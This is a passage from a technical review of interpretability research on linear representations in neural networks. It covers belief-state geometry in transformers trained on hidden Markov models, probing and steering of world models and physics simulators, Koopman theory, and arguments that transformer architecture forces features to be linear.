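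In Mess3, the belief and the probabilities of the next symbol are invertible linear functions of each other, so a linear probe cannot show which of them the network represents. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, RRXOR, which emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances in the network's representation matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The representation therefore included information useful only for predicting later bits.

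However, no single layer encoded the RRXOR beliefs linearly. The linear map worked only when fitted to all the layers together, which also gave it more activations to fit with. The shuffling control covered only Mess3.

Perfect prediction doesn't require linear beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with weights set by hand by Rick Goldstein that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. An ideal predictor has to keep the information in the belief, but not in linear form, so when trained networks represent it linearly, something about training must favour that form.

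These experiments decode the beliefs but don't edit them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) runs causal tests on the same Mess3 network and argues that fitting probes without regularisation favours directions that give the wrong results under intervention. The expected result of an edit also depends on which belief is edited. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) separates the belief about the state that emitted the latest symbol, 0.727 in the two-state example, from the belief about the state that will emit the next one, 0.682. A linear probe can't distinguish them, because each is a linear function of the other. But setting the first belief to certainty in A should make the next symbol a 1 with probability 0.75, while setting the second to certainty in A should make that probability 0.8.

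### How attention constrains the update

The exact update is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before. Attention instead adds up contributions from earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this mismatch.

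One proposal is that attention treats each symbol as separate evidence. It starts from the long-run distribution and adds the shift that each symbol would cause by itself, multiplied by an eigenvalue of T for every step since. In the two-state example, a 1 shifts the belief by 0.227 and the eigenvalue is 0.8. After two 1s, the sum is 0.5 + 0.182 + 0.145 = 0.827, compared with an exact belief of 0.781. After a long run of 1s, the sum approaches 1.41, which is too large to be a probability, while the exact belief approaches 0.85. A later nonlinear step has to correct the sum.

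The trained networks followed this scheme closely. Attention weights decayed with distance at the predicted rate, almost regardless of which symbols appeared. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the additive formula and differed from the true belief geometry. The MLP then warped this fractal into the true geometry. The additive formula fitted best when the symbols were moderately informative.

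Some settings of Mess3 have a negative eigenvalue, so a symbol's effect should change sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, and networks with one attention head predicted worse in this case. In networks with two heads, one head handled even distances and the other odd distances, with opposite signs. The architecture therefore strongly affected the intermediate activations, but the final geometry was the one the process required. Piotrowski and colleagues leave open why gradient descent finds this solution.

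### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks have no attention and read a sequence one symbol at a time, so they can be used to test whether linear beliefs depend on the transformer design. Riechers and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks on Mess3 and two processes that no finite HMM can generate. Three numbers, updated by matrices and then normalised, still predict these two processes exactly, but the numbers are not probabilities of hidden states. The mathematics of a single quantum bit describes one of these two processes, though the networks do only ordinary arithmetic.

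All the architectures learned essentially the same geometry. For transformers and LSTMs, the angles between beliefs after the linear map matched the true angles with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. The fit was poor for untrained networks. Attention is therefore not necessary for a linear encoding of beliefs. But all these networks multiply by matrices, end in a linear readout and a softmax, and minimize the same loss, so these shared features could still be the cause.

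*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports less uniform results across architectures for a five-state HMM. A linear probe for the uncertainty (entropy) of the belief reached an R² of 0.40 on Mamba, a newer sequence model without attention, and 0.004 on an LSTM. This is compatible with the earlier result, because entropy is a nonlinear function of the belief and the LSTM had failed to learn the task under that training procedure. The results suggest that an architecture has to predict well before it has the expected geometry.

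### Beliefs about several things at once

Suppose a text depends on two independent yes-or-no facts, with probabilities p and q. The joint belief has four entries, such as pq for both facts being true. A network could store all four entries or only p and q. If it stores only p and q, a linear readout can't recover pq, because pq is not a weighted sum of p and q. Storing the separate probabilities takes only n numbers for n such facts, while the full joint belief takes 2ⁿ − 1, since its entries sum to 1.

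Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes into a single token stream with a vocabulary of 432. A joint belief about the hidden states varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in activations, and the separate beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Results were similar with a 480-dimensional residual stream, which had room for all 242 dimensions.

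They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. Even so, the networks first used about 10 dimensions and expanded only later in training. The larger representation eventually gives a lower loss, so the early tendency to store the beliefs separately must come from the network or the way it learns. Small recurrent networks showed the same pattern, but in wider ones and in LSTMs, the variance was spread over more dimensions.

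An observer can also hold separate beliefs about processes that influence each other, provided it sees every signal that passes between them. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the outputs of two interacting agents and recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. When they replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the new correct predictions. Steering worked less well for some other processes.

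A further experiment hid one agent's outputs. Representing the exact beliefs then took about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the number of dimensions that held 95% of the networks' variance rose from 16 to 27 on average. Since the agents stayed the same and only their visible outputs changed, a network's geometry reflects the world as it appears in the network's data.

This also helps explain why linear probes recover a separate belief about each square from Othello-GPT. The moves determine the board, so the ideal belief is certainty about one position, which is the same as certainty about each of the 64 squares. The network can therefore store beliefs about the squares separately instead of storing a probability for every possible board, which would require an impossibly long list.

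### Whether the softmax forces the result

A transformer's unembedding is a matrix, so the scores it produces, called logits, are linear in the last layer's activations. Logits are logarithms of probabilities, up to a shared constant. Linear beliefs would make the probabilities themselves linear, which is a different requirement. In the two-state example, the logit for 1 minus the logit for 0 has to equal

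ln[(0.3 + 0.5b_A) / (0.7 − 0.5b_A)]

The log-odds are −0.85 when b_A is 0 and 1.39 when b_A is 1. When b_A is 0.5, they are 0.20, whereas a linear function of b_A would give 0.27, so a network that held only b_A in its last layer couldn't produce exact predictions. The readout requires log-probabilities to be linear in that layer, which doesn't by itself explain why beliefs are linear.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) shows how a transformer can satisfy both requirements. In the paper's construction, the residual stream holds the probabilities of several candidate tasks as coefficients of fixed vectors. Later layers mix the tasks' predictions and compute an approximate logarithm of the result, which the softmax turns back into probabilities.

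The two kinds of linearity are hard to tell apart, though, when beliefs stay away from 0 and 1. In the two-state example, b_A stays between about 0.13 and 0.85 even after long runs of 1s or 0s. If beliefs are spread evenly over that range, a straight line explains more than 99% of the variation in the logits. A probe could then score well on beliefs only because the network encodes the logits linearly.

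Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, distinguished beliefs about the hidden state from next-letter probabilities in existing language models. They gave six models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models (HMMs), and predicted the beliefs from the activations with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. For two of the four families of HMM, the activations predicted beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities or their logarithms did. For Mess3 there was no such gap, as expected. However, strings with only short-range patterns also gave high scores in most families, so part of the score came from something other than beliefs about the hidden state.

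They also replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. Doing this in the final third of the layers moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. Editing the belief also changed the log-probabilities that probes could read in later layers, except in the Gemma models. One would expect this if the models compute log-probabilities from beliefs. It is still unresolved whether the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next letter influences later predictions.

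### What remains open for real language

Nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs for ordinary text, because nobody has a list of its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) gets around this by adding a hidden variable. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden variable, and it changed over time by moving to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text encoded the ideal belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text that jumped between the eight directions in no particular order, reached 0.41 on the ring-ordered text. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only the difference of 0.08 reflects knowledge of how the variable moves. The first network's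 average activations for the eight states also contained a ring in the correct order, which fitted better than any of the 2,519 alternative orders.

The joint belief about everything relevant to a text would also have far more entries than a residual stream has dimensions, as the 2024 study by Shai and colleagues acknowledges, so a language model must compress it. One way is to keep a separate belief about each hidden variable, but the hidden variables of language are unlikely to be fully independent.

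Beliefs about continuous variables need compression too, since they can have infinitely many entries. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that language models represent their estimates of the mean and spread of a distribution of numbers on curved surfaces. This curvature is compatible with a linear encoding of beliefs. Bell curves form a curved surface even in a space that represents all distributions linearly, because the average of two bell curves with different centres is not a bell curve. But steering in a straight line between two points on that surface would pass through beliefs that the model normally never has.

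*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) reports the most direct search for belief geometries in a model of ordinary language. Levinson looked in Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle or tetrahedron, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. Only one of those five had corners with meanings clear enough for a steering test, and it seemed to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Its steering score was 0.42, compared with up to 0.36 for random groups of features. Levinson regards this as preliminary evidence, and confirming it would require text with reliable labels for such hidden variables.

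## What has been found inside networks trained on dynamical systems

Researchers know the exact equations of a simulated physical system, unlike those behind ordinary text. They can work out in advance which quantities evolve linearly, such as Koopman eigenfunctions, then check whether a trained network represents them. If linear features come from linear structure in the world, a linear probe should recover these eigenfunctions more accurately than other functions that carry the same information. Systems with several attractors should also be harder to represent linearly, because they usually have no continuous linear embedding.

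Most studies have tested the simpler question of whether a linear probe can recover ordinary physical variables, such as a ball's position. How informative their results are depends on what the probes were compared with.

### Controls for a probe

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two networks that simulate Atari games by predicting the next frame from past frames and the player's actions. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which generates each frame by gradually removing noise. Zhang collected activations for 10,000 frames of each game, read the true object positions from the console's memory, and trained linear and MLP probes at every layer to predict them.

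At the best layers, nonlinear (MLP) probes were only slightly better than linear probes at recovering the ball's horizontal position. In Breakout, the best linear probes reached an R² of 0.85 on IRIS and 0.81 on DIAMOND, and the best MLP probes reached 0.91 on both. In Pong, the linear probes reached 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND, and the MLP probes reached 0.995 and 0.99.

Results differed in other layers. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball in Breakout scored −0.27, worse than always guessing the average, while an MLP probe scored 0.91. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer scored 0.95. The form of the representation therefore depended on both the layer and the game.

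Linear probes gave these R² scores in Breakout:

| What the probe read | Ball (horizontal) | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first control is to probe the raw input. Linear probes recover the paddle almost perfectly from both networks, but they also do so from the pixels, so this result is no evidence that the networks learned anything. The ball result seems to be stronger evidence because the pixel probe failed, but overfitting may explain part of that failure. When Zhang shuffled the labels, leaving nothing to learn, the probes scored about −0.5, whereas a well-regularised probe would have scored about 0.

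Comparing the trained network with an untrained one shows how much of the probe's score comes from training. This comparison is needed because a wide random network can support an excellent linear probe, as Kutluozen and colleagues found. Here the untrained network was an easy baseline to beat, because it lost even the paddle's position, which the pixels contain.

Probing the network at an intermediate stage also helps. A probe on IRIS's frame compressor, which handles one frame at a time, already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball. The transformer, which does the predicting, added only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer deals mainly with change over time, which probes on single frames cannot fully assess. The linear readout of the ball is therefore weak evidence about dynamics.

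Zhang tried the remaining control, intervention, by adding increasing amounts of each probe's direction to a middle layer of IRIS. The predicted tokens changed more as the amount grew, with a correlation of at least 0.96. But adding more of almost any direction would also change the output more. A more convincing experiment would show that the predicted ball moves the right way, and that random directions of the same length don't move it.

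*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) comes closer to this standard. It describes steering three video diffusion models that generate clips of a rolling ball. The researchers chose random seeds for which the ball rolled left, pushed the activations towards a probe's "right" direction, and counted how often the ball then rolled right. Some clips reversed in all three models, and because the seed stayed the same, the steering caused those reversals. However, the push used a separate vector for each token of the video rather than one direction shared by the whole clip.

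### Position along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) trained a network on mountain car, a game in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. An encoder turns each frame into 64 activations. A recurrent layer combines these with the player's action and with its memory of earlier frames, and a decoder draws the next frame.

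The encoder's activations, averaged for each position of the car, formed a thin curve with neighbouring positions next to each other. The curve bent back on itself, so the activations for the left wall were close to those for the goal at the opposite end.

The researchers then moved the activations in 20 steps from those for position −0.4 to those for position 0.4. When the steps followed the curve, the decoded frames showed the car climbing smoothly. When the steps followed a straight line, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end point. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the experiment, adds that some straight lines run into the activations for an unrelated position, and the car jumps there.

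Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances in the network's "behaviour", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But for this network they calculated behaviour from how close the encoder's activations were to each position's average, not from the predicted frames. Some of the agreement therefore follows from how they calculated behaviour, and the decoded frames are better evidence. The frames in Goodfire's interactive demonstration are weaker evidence, because each is a blend of the 20 real frames whose activations are nearest. A blurry frame there means no real activations are nearby.

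### How a curve can have a linear readout

A linear probe can work well on a curved representation. Suppose a network stores an angle θ between −90 and 90 degrees as the activations (cos θ, sin θ), which trace half a circle. If the angles are evenly spread, a linear probe that uses only the second activation explains 98.6% of the variance in θ, the same share as for the particle diffusing between two walls.

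Steering in a straight line still fails. The line from one end of the half circle, (0, −1), to the other, (0, 1), passes through (0, 0), where the probe gives the correct midpoint, θ = 0. But the network's real activations for θ = 0 are (1, 0), and later layers never received anything like (0, 0) during training. The decoder can therefore produce a garbled frame even when the probe gives the intended value.

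If the curve closes into a full circle, the same kind of probe explains only 61% of the variance. The probe can do much better if the closed curve winds through more dimensions. If the activations also include the cosine and sine of 2θ, 3θ, …, 10θ, a linear probe explains 94%, and most of the remaining error is near the point where the two ends meet.

The correlation of 0.06 for straight-line distances also does not rule out a linear readout. If each of 50 positions had its own axis, every position would be equally far from every other, so straight-line distance would not show which positions are neighbours. A linear probe with weights from 1 to 50 would still read the position exactly.

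Koopman theory does not predict a straight line for the car's position. In the standard version of the game, gravity changes the velocity by −0.0025 cos(3p) at each step, where p is the position. If θ = 3p + π/2, then cos(3p) = sin θ, and the car obeys the equation of a pendulum whose lowest point is at p = −0.52. Without pushes, and as long as it doesn't hit the left wall, the car therefore swings at a frequency that depends on its energy. As with the pendulum, no finite list of continuous observables that determines its position evolves linearly. The player's pushes don't change this, because they act on the part of the system that contains the nonlinearity.

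The encoder that produced the curve also receives only one frame at a time, so it cannot detect velocity. The curve's shape may reflect how similar the frames look as much as how the car moves.

### Oscillators

A mass on a frictionless spring is a better test case because its position x and velocity v already evolve linearly. If ω is the frequency and Δt the time between measurements, the exact update is

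next x = cos(ωΔt) x + (sin(ωΔt)/ω) v

next v = −ω sin(ωΔt) x + cos(ωΔt) v

For example, if ω is 2 and Δt is a quarter of a cycle, a position of 1 and a velocity of 0 become a position of 0 and a velocity of −2. The four coefficients form the Koopman matrix for these two observables.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the next position and velocity in a series. Each series had its own frequency and time step, which the network had to infer from earlier points. The researchers then asked whether the networks computed with the exact matrix or with one of two approximations used in numerical simulation, linear multistep methods and Taylor expansion.

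Linear probes recovered the matrix with an R² of up to 0.84, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for the quantities that the approximations need. Conversely, the matrix explained up to 78% of the variance in a layer's activations, while those quantities explained up to 42% and 53%. When the researchers replaced a layer's activations with ones generated from the matrix alone, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than a baseline that always guessed the average. When they used either approximation's quantities instead, only 11 did. Altering Δt in the generated activations changed the predictions roughly as a different time step should.

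One of their checks would be useful in other probing studies. They built artificial activations from the exact matrix, without using either of the two approximations, and then probed them for both. The scores were close to those from the real networks, so a quantity can have a good linear readout merely because it is correlated with the one the network uses.

The results were much weaker for springs with friction, where the matrix explained at most 16% of the variance in activations. Kantamneni and colleagues caution against generalising from the frictionless case.

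Koopman theory helps interpret what these networks do. Because the frequency varies from series to series, it must be part of the state, and then no fixed matrix works for all series, just as none works for all swings of a pendulum. Lusch and colleagues solved that problem with a network whose matrix depends on the state. The transformers appear to have learned a similar solution. They represent the coefficients linearly, but applying them means multiplying one stored quantity by another, which is nonlinear.

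Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, gave single-layer transformers only positions, so the networks had to use past positions to make up for the missing velocities. One of their systems has two connected masses and vibrates at two frequencies. Describing this motion linearly takes four coordinates, which four successive positions of one mass can supply. The network's predictions missed the true frequencies when it was given three positions of one mass, but contained both when it was given four. This agrees with the theory, although the evidence comes from the network's predictions, not its activations.

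The architecture also limited what the network could predict. Predicting an oscillator from its last two positions can require a positive weight on one and a negative weight on the other. A single attention head cannot provide both signs, and the one-head network failed in that case. Two heads solved the problem, as they did for the hidden Markov models with a negative eigenvalue.

### A robot policy

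*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali et al., 2025) uses Koopman theory to justify probing a network for future states. OpenVLA is a seven-billion-parameter network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot arm's next movement. It was trained to imitate demonstrations, not to predict what the camera would show next.

The researchers summarised each scene by averaging OpenVLA's embeddings of the image patches. They trained probes to predict how this average would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Predicting the change is a stricter test than predicting the later scene, which is almost identical to the current one. Across four groups of simulated tasks, the best R² was between 0.09 and 0.18 for one step and between 0.52 and 0.67 for 30 steps. Scores were higher over longer intervals because changes over a single step were mostly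 noise.

Probes that could use activations from OpenVLA's layers beat probes on the embeddings alone in every comparison. This advantage was smaller and less consistent for an early version of the network. Linear probes outscored MLP probes in 42 of 48 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 95% level in 13 of those, and no MLP probe was significantly better. The data covered only 400 episodes, which may have put the MLPs at a disadvantage.

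The theorem in the paper treats the activations as an EDMD dictionary. If the activations can together express any observable, a linear map can predict every observable at a chosen future time, with an error that shrinks to zero as the amount of data and the number of activations grow without limit. The same holds for polynomials or any other complete set of functions. The theorem therefore supports linear probing as a method, but it gives no reason to expect good predictions from the 4,096 activations in one of OpenVLA's layers.

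The probes may also have succeeded without OpenVLA having a model of its surroundings. Once its activations encode a leftward arm movement, they contain information about the next few frames. An intervention could help separate an intended movement from a predicted result, but the researchers couldn't run one because of the averaging over image patches. Their probes also map activations to later embeddings, not later activations, so they don't test whether the activations evolve linearly.

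### Steering physics and video models

Walrus is a large transformer that predicts the next state of many kinds of simulation, including fluids, exploding stars and chemical reactions. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for steering directions in Walrus's last layer before the decoder. They averaged the activations for flows with vortices and subtracted the average for smooth flows. Adding this difference to the activations for a smooth flow produced vortices, and subtracting it from those for a swirling flow removed them. They found similar directions for diffusion and the speed of the simulation.

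The vortex direction also worked in systems it didn't come from. It increased rotation in a simulation of colliding gases. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid to rotate, it turned drifting spots into spirals.

The response was not always linear. The original direction has a separate vector for each place in the simulation, and subtracting it from a smooth flow should have flattened the pressure pattern but inverted it. Averaging the direction over all places gave weaker but more natural effects. If a flow was far from forming vortices, creating one took a push strong enough to distort the pressure and velocity fields.

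Koopman theory doesn't explain why these features should be directions. The strength of diffusion is constant within each simulation, so it evolves linearly no matter how a network encodes it, as a fixed category does. Subtracting one group's average activation from another's also gives a direction, regardless of how the activations between them are arranged. A researcher would have to plot the activations for intermediate strengths of diffusion to learn whether they lie on a straight line or a curve.

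*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that a single variable can occupy many directions in activation space. The researchers trained successive probes for an object's direction of motion, each perpendicular to the earlier ones, until the R² fell below 0.1, which took 25 probes. They then steered clips of objects moving in eight directions towards 90 degrees and checked the result with a new probe. Its average error was 82.9 degrees without steering, above 50 with up to five probe directions, and 11.9 with 20. A cosine and a sine are enough to specify an angle, so the structure of the world doesn't account for this redundancy. The new probe measured only the edited activations, so these results don't show whether the object in the video changed course.

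### Forecasting chaotic systems

In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to forecast one variable of one system, then gave them data from a system they had not been trained on. Over 100 pairs of systems, the forecasts beat simple baselines such as predicting the average.

The researchers treated the last few values of a series as its state and counted how often the transformer's forecasts went from each state to each other state. This gave a table of transition probabilities, which is an estimate of the Perron–Frobenius operator. Its leading eigenvalues closely matched those of the true system, which the researchers calculated using all of its variables. The corresponding eigenvectors marked regions where a trajectory lingers before moving on.

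The transformers also adapted to the complexity of the new system. When the researchers increased the number of variables in a standard chaotic system from 3 to 25, the number of past values that best accounted for the forecasts grew in proportion to the dimension of the attractor. A measure of the dimension of the attention patterns grew too.

These regions resemble basins that trajectories eventually leave, and the slowest eigenfunctions approximately label them. If the transformer stores these labels as directions, that would be good evidence that linear representations reflect structure in the world. But Bao and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues from the forecasts, and any accurate forecaster would give similar ones, whatever form its activations took. Probing the activations for the slow eigenfunctions would test for such directions.

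### Testing the predictions directly

None of these studies compared eigenfunctions with other functions of the same state. The cycle example would allow a simple comparison, because the radius r does not evolve linearly but w = r⁻² − 1 does, and each determines the other. An experimenter could turn the states into images, train a network to predict the next image, and probe it for both r and w.

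One of the two variables, w or r, may be easier to read from the images, so the experimenter should compare how much each score improves on the raw pixels and on an untrained network. If networks learn linear coordinates, training should improve the readout of w more than the readout of r. The experimenter should also vary the predictor. If w gains more only when the predictor is a single matrix, the training set-up is responsible. If w also gains more with a flexible nonlinear predictor, and with several architectures, structure in the world becomes a much better explanation. The LeJEPA experiments made a similar comparison between worlds, but they varied the distribution of the hidden variables, not whether the probed variable was an eigenfunction.

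To test the prediction about attractors, an experimenter could simulate a ball rolling with friction and change the landscape from one valley to two while keeping the images and the network the same. Because the prediction concerns linear evolution, the experimenter would have to fit a matrix that maps the activations at one step to those at the next. Probing for the ball's position would not be enough, because the position is equally visible in both landscapes and could have a perfect linear readout in both.

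Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, fitted matrices of this kind to the recorded states and actions of game-playing agents, not to their activations. The fits revealed changes that did not show up in the agents' scores. In a pole-balancing game, one group of agents scored about the same for 1,000 rounds of training while the fitted dynamics became more stable, and their scores later rose sharply.

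If the rolling ball has only one valley, a single matrix applied to the trained network's activations should predict well from every starting point. If there are two valleys, a continuous basin label could still let the matrix predict well within each basin, with the errors concentrated near the ridge.

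## Linear structure imposed by the architecture

Neural network layers usually pass information to one another through linear maps, whether the network models springs, fluids or Atari games. A feature might therefore be linear because the next layer could not pick it out otherwise. Transformers are useful for examining this explanation because it is clear which of their parts are linear.

### What a matrix can pick out

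The residual stream is linear because layers only add to it. If an early layer adds 2d, where d is a direction, that contribution stays in the stream until a later layer adds something that cancels or obscures it.

An attention head gives each position a weight by comparing vectors and applying a softmax, so this step is nonlinear. It then multiplies each position's vector x by two matrices, the value matrix V and the output matrix O, and adds up the results:

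head output = a₁OVx₁ + a₂OVx₂ + …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights. Suppose x₁ contains 3d and x₂ contains d. The head's output then contains (3a₁ + a₂) times the vector OVd. As Saurez and colleagues point out, the weights control how much of the feature arrives, while the matrices fix the direction along which it arrives.

An attention head multiplies the activation vector x by a value matrix V, and many changes to x have no effect on Vx. If x has 512 dimensions and Vx has 64, V maps a subspace of at least 448 dimensions to zero. A head can carry a feature to another position only if the feature changes x in a way that also changes Vx. The unembedding matrix has a row for every token and usually discards much less. But it computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so that layer has to encode the information that determines the scores in a form that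 a weighted sum can use.

An MLP also begins with a matrix multiplication, so each neuron starts from a weighted sum of the stream. Garg and colleagues quote a 2022 argument by Elhage and colleagues that a neuron in the next layer can select a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction, but not if it is stored nonlinearly.

Layer normalisation comes before most of these matrices. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and rescales each activation by a learned factor. The division is nonlinear, but it multiplies the whole vector by one number. Saurez and colleagues prove that a fixed direction stays fixed after normalisation, unless it has the same value on every axis, in which case subtracting the mean removes it. But the feature's strength then depends on the rest of the vector.

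### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

Saurez and colleagues call the value and output matrices, taken together, and the unembedding "linear interfaces". Their theorem concerns a feature f that has a value f(c) in every context c, where a context is a text and a position in it. Let x(c) be the network's vector there. They call f communicable through an interface W if it meets two conditions:

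- At least two different contexts share a value of f, as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" do.
- Some fixed list of weights φ satisfies φ·Wx(c) = g(f(c)) in every context, where g turns the feature's values into numbers.

The theorem is that the part of x(c) that carries a communicable feature lies in the same subspace in every context.

To prove it, let w = Wᵀφ, so that φ·Wx = w·x. If f has the same value in contexts c₁ and c₂, then w·x(c₁) = w·x(c₂), so x(c₁) − x(c₂) is perpendicular to w. Every x(c) is the sum of a part along w and a part perpendicular to w, and only the part along w affects the readout. Since w depends on the interface and the feature but not on the context, the line through w is the required subspace. A category with several values may need several readouts, and Saurez and colleagues argue that K − 1 dimensions are enough for K values.

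The proof is correct but uses nothing specific to transformers. It works for any collection of vectors, even random ones, as long as some weighted sum matches f. All the linearity comes from the definition of "communicable", which already requires a linear readout. The theorem constrains the form of features that meet the definition, but doesn't show that sentiment, latitude or any other particular feature meets it.

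The architecture directly guarantees linearity only for the quantities its matrices compute. For example, the difference between two tokens' scores is always a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. A network can use other features without this guarantee. In Othello, a few neurons could compute a disc's colour from its owner and the player to move, even though no weighted sum of those two gives the colour. Features that affect only the attention weights also lack this guarantee, as Saurez and colleagues acknowledge. Recurrent networks also read their memory through matrices, yet some store the order of tokens in nonlinear, onion-shaped codes.

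It is easier to show that an architecture can represent a feature linearly. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) explicitly constructs a transformer that keeps a grammar's symbols in low-dimensional linear subspaces, where a simple linear map can separate them. How ordinary training would arrive at such a transformer remains an open question.

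Saurez and colleagues also argue from limited width that features should be communicable. A 4,000-dimensional unembedding can't hold 50,000 mutually perpendicular rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. They argue that the most efficient arrangement builds each row from a few shared features. The rows for "cat" and "dog" would both include a "mammal" direction, so "mammal" would have a linear readout. But limited width guarantees only that the rows are combinations of 4,000 directions, and whether any of those directions represents "mammal" depends on how people use the words.

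### Reading a feature and writing it

The theorem's direction w reads the feature, but it may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the feature changes. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) then reads "cat" perfectly, because it gives 1 for the "cat" vector and 0 for the "happy" vector. A probe with weights (0, 1) likewise reads "happy" perfectly. A text with 2 units of "cat" and 3 of "happy" has activations (5, 3), from which the two probes recover 2 and 3.

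Steering with the wrong vector has side effects. Adding the writing direction (1, 0) raises "cat" by one and leaves "happy" unchanged. Adding the reading direction, which is the probe's weights (1, −1), raises "cat" by two and lowers "happy" by one. Garg and colleagues construct a code in which every feature's reading and writing directions are nearly perpendicular and the writing directions of different features are nearly parallel, yet linear readout still works. The reading and writing directions have to agree only if the vectors all have lengths close to 1 and the readout is accurate.

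*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object. If a change of units multiplies the first activation by 10, the "cat" steering vector changes from (1, 0) to (10, 0), but its probe changes from (1, −1) to (0.1, −1). Some claims about geometry also depend on where in the transformer one measures. Attention compares positions by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. Applying an invertible matrix to all the queries and compensating for it in the keys leaves the network's output unchanged, but can change the angles between features. If two features are perpendicular in a head's keys, that is therefore a property of one choice of weights, and other weights could produce the same output without it. This particular change does not affect the residual stream.

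Saurez and colleagues also claim that the token "France" itself provides the direction for the France feature. This claim is about how the feature is written, so it needs separate evidence. The researchers compared the vectors for class names with the average vectors for prompts that describe a class without naming it. In LLaMA3-8B, between 86 and 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset, put class names closer to their own descriptions than to those of other classes. With the names' vectors as untrained probes, the best head sorted descriptions of animals into six groups with 84% accuracy. In GPT2-Small, the best head reached 25%, compared with 17% for guessing. Picking the best of many heads inflates both scores. The results suggest that larger models reuse directions across contexts, but they can't show that linear interfaces are the reason, because all the models tested have them.

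### Taking away the linear output

Saurez and colleagues' modular division experiment is a better test because it replaces one interface, the unembedding, with an MLP. The transformer was then correct about 95% of the time and the linear probe about 20%.

This gap could not occur with an ordinary unembedding, because the output layer would itself be a linear readout. A network that answered 95% of questions correctly would show that a linear readout can do the same. The experiment tests whether training makes the answer linear when nothing requires it to. Training did so only in the runs where the numbers formed a circle.

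A circle suits a linear readout well. If the network puts the answer at angle θ, and the number k belongs at angle θₖ, the readout can score k by

cos(θ − θₖ) = cos θₖ cos θ + sin θₖ sin θ

which is a weighted sum of the point's two coordinates and is largest for the right answer. The margin is thin, since neighbouring numbers score 0.998 when the right one scores 1, but further circles that wind round at other speeds can widen it.

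The MLP head also begins with a matrix, so a linear map was applied to the hidden state even in the runs where the probe failed. The weighted sums it computed were linearly readable by construction, but they weren't the answers. The architecture ensures that some quantities have a linear readout, and training determines which ones. The architecture can explain why a concept people have a name for is linearly readable only if some later matrix requires that concept by itself, instead of a mixture that an MLP can separate. The failed runs are also evidence that gradient descent's own biases don't reliably make an answer linear.

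### More features than dimensions

If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a layer could hold no more features than it has dimensions. Networks can avoid this limit by letting directions overlap, which is known as superposition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) illustrates the additive coding that superposition relies on with an image network. The activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball approximately equal the activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline in the activations, but not in the pixels.

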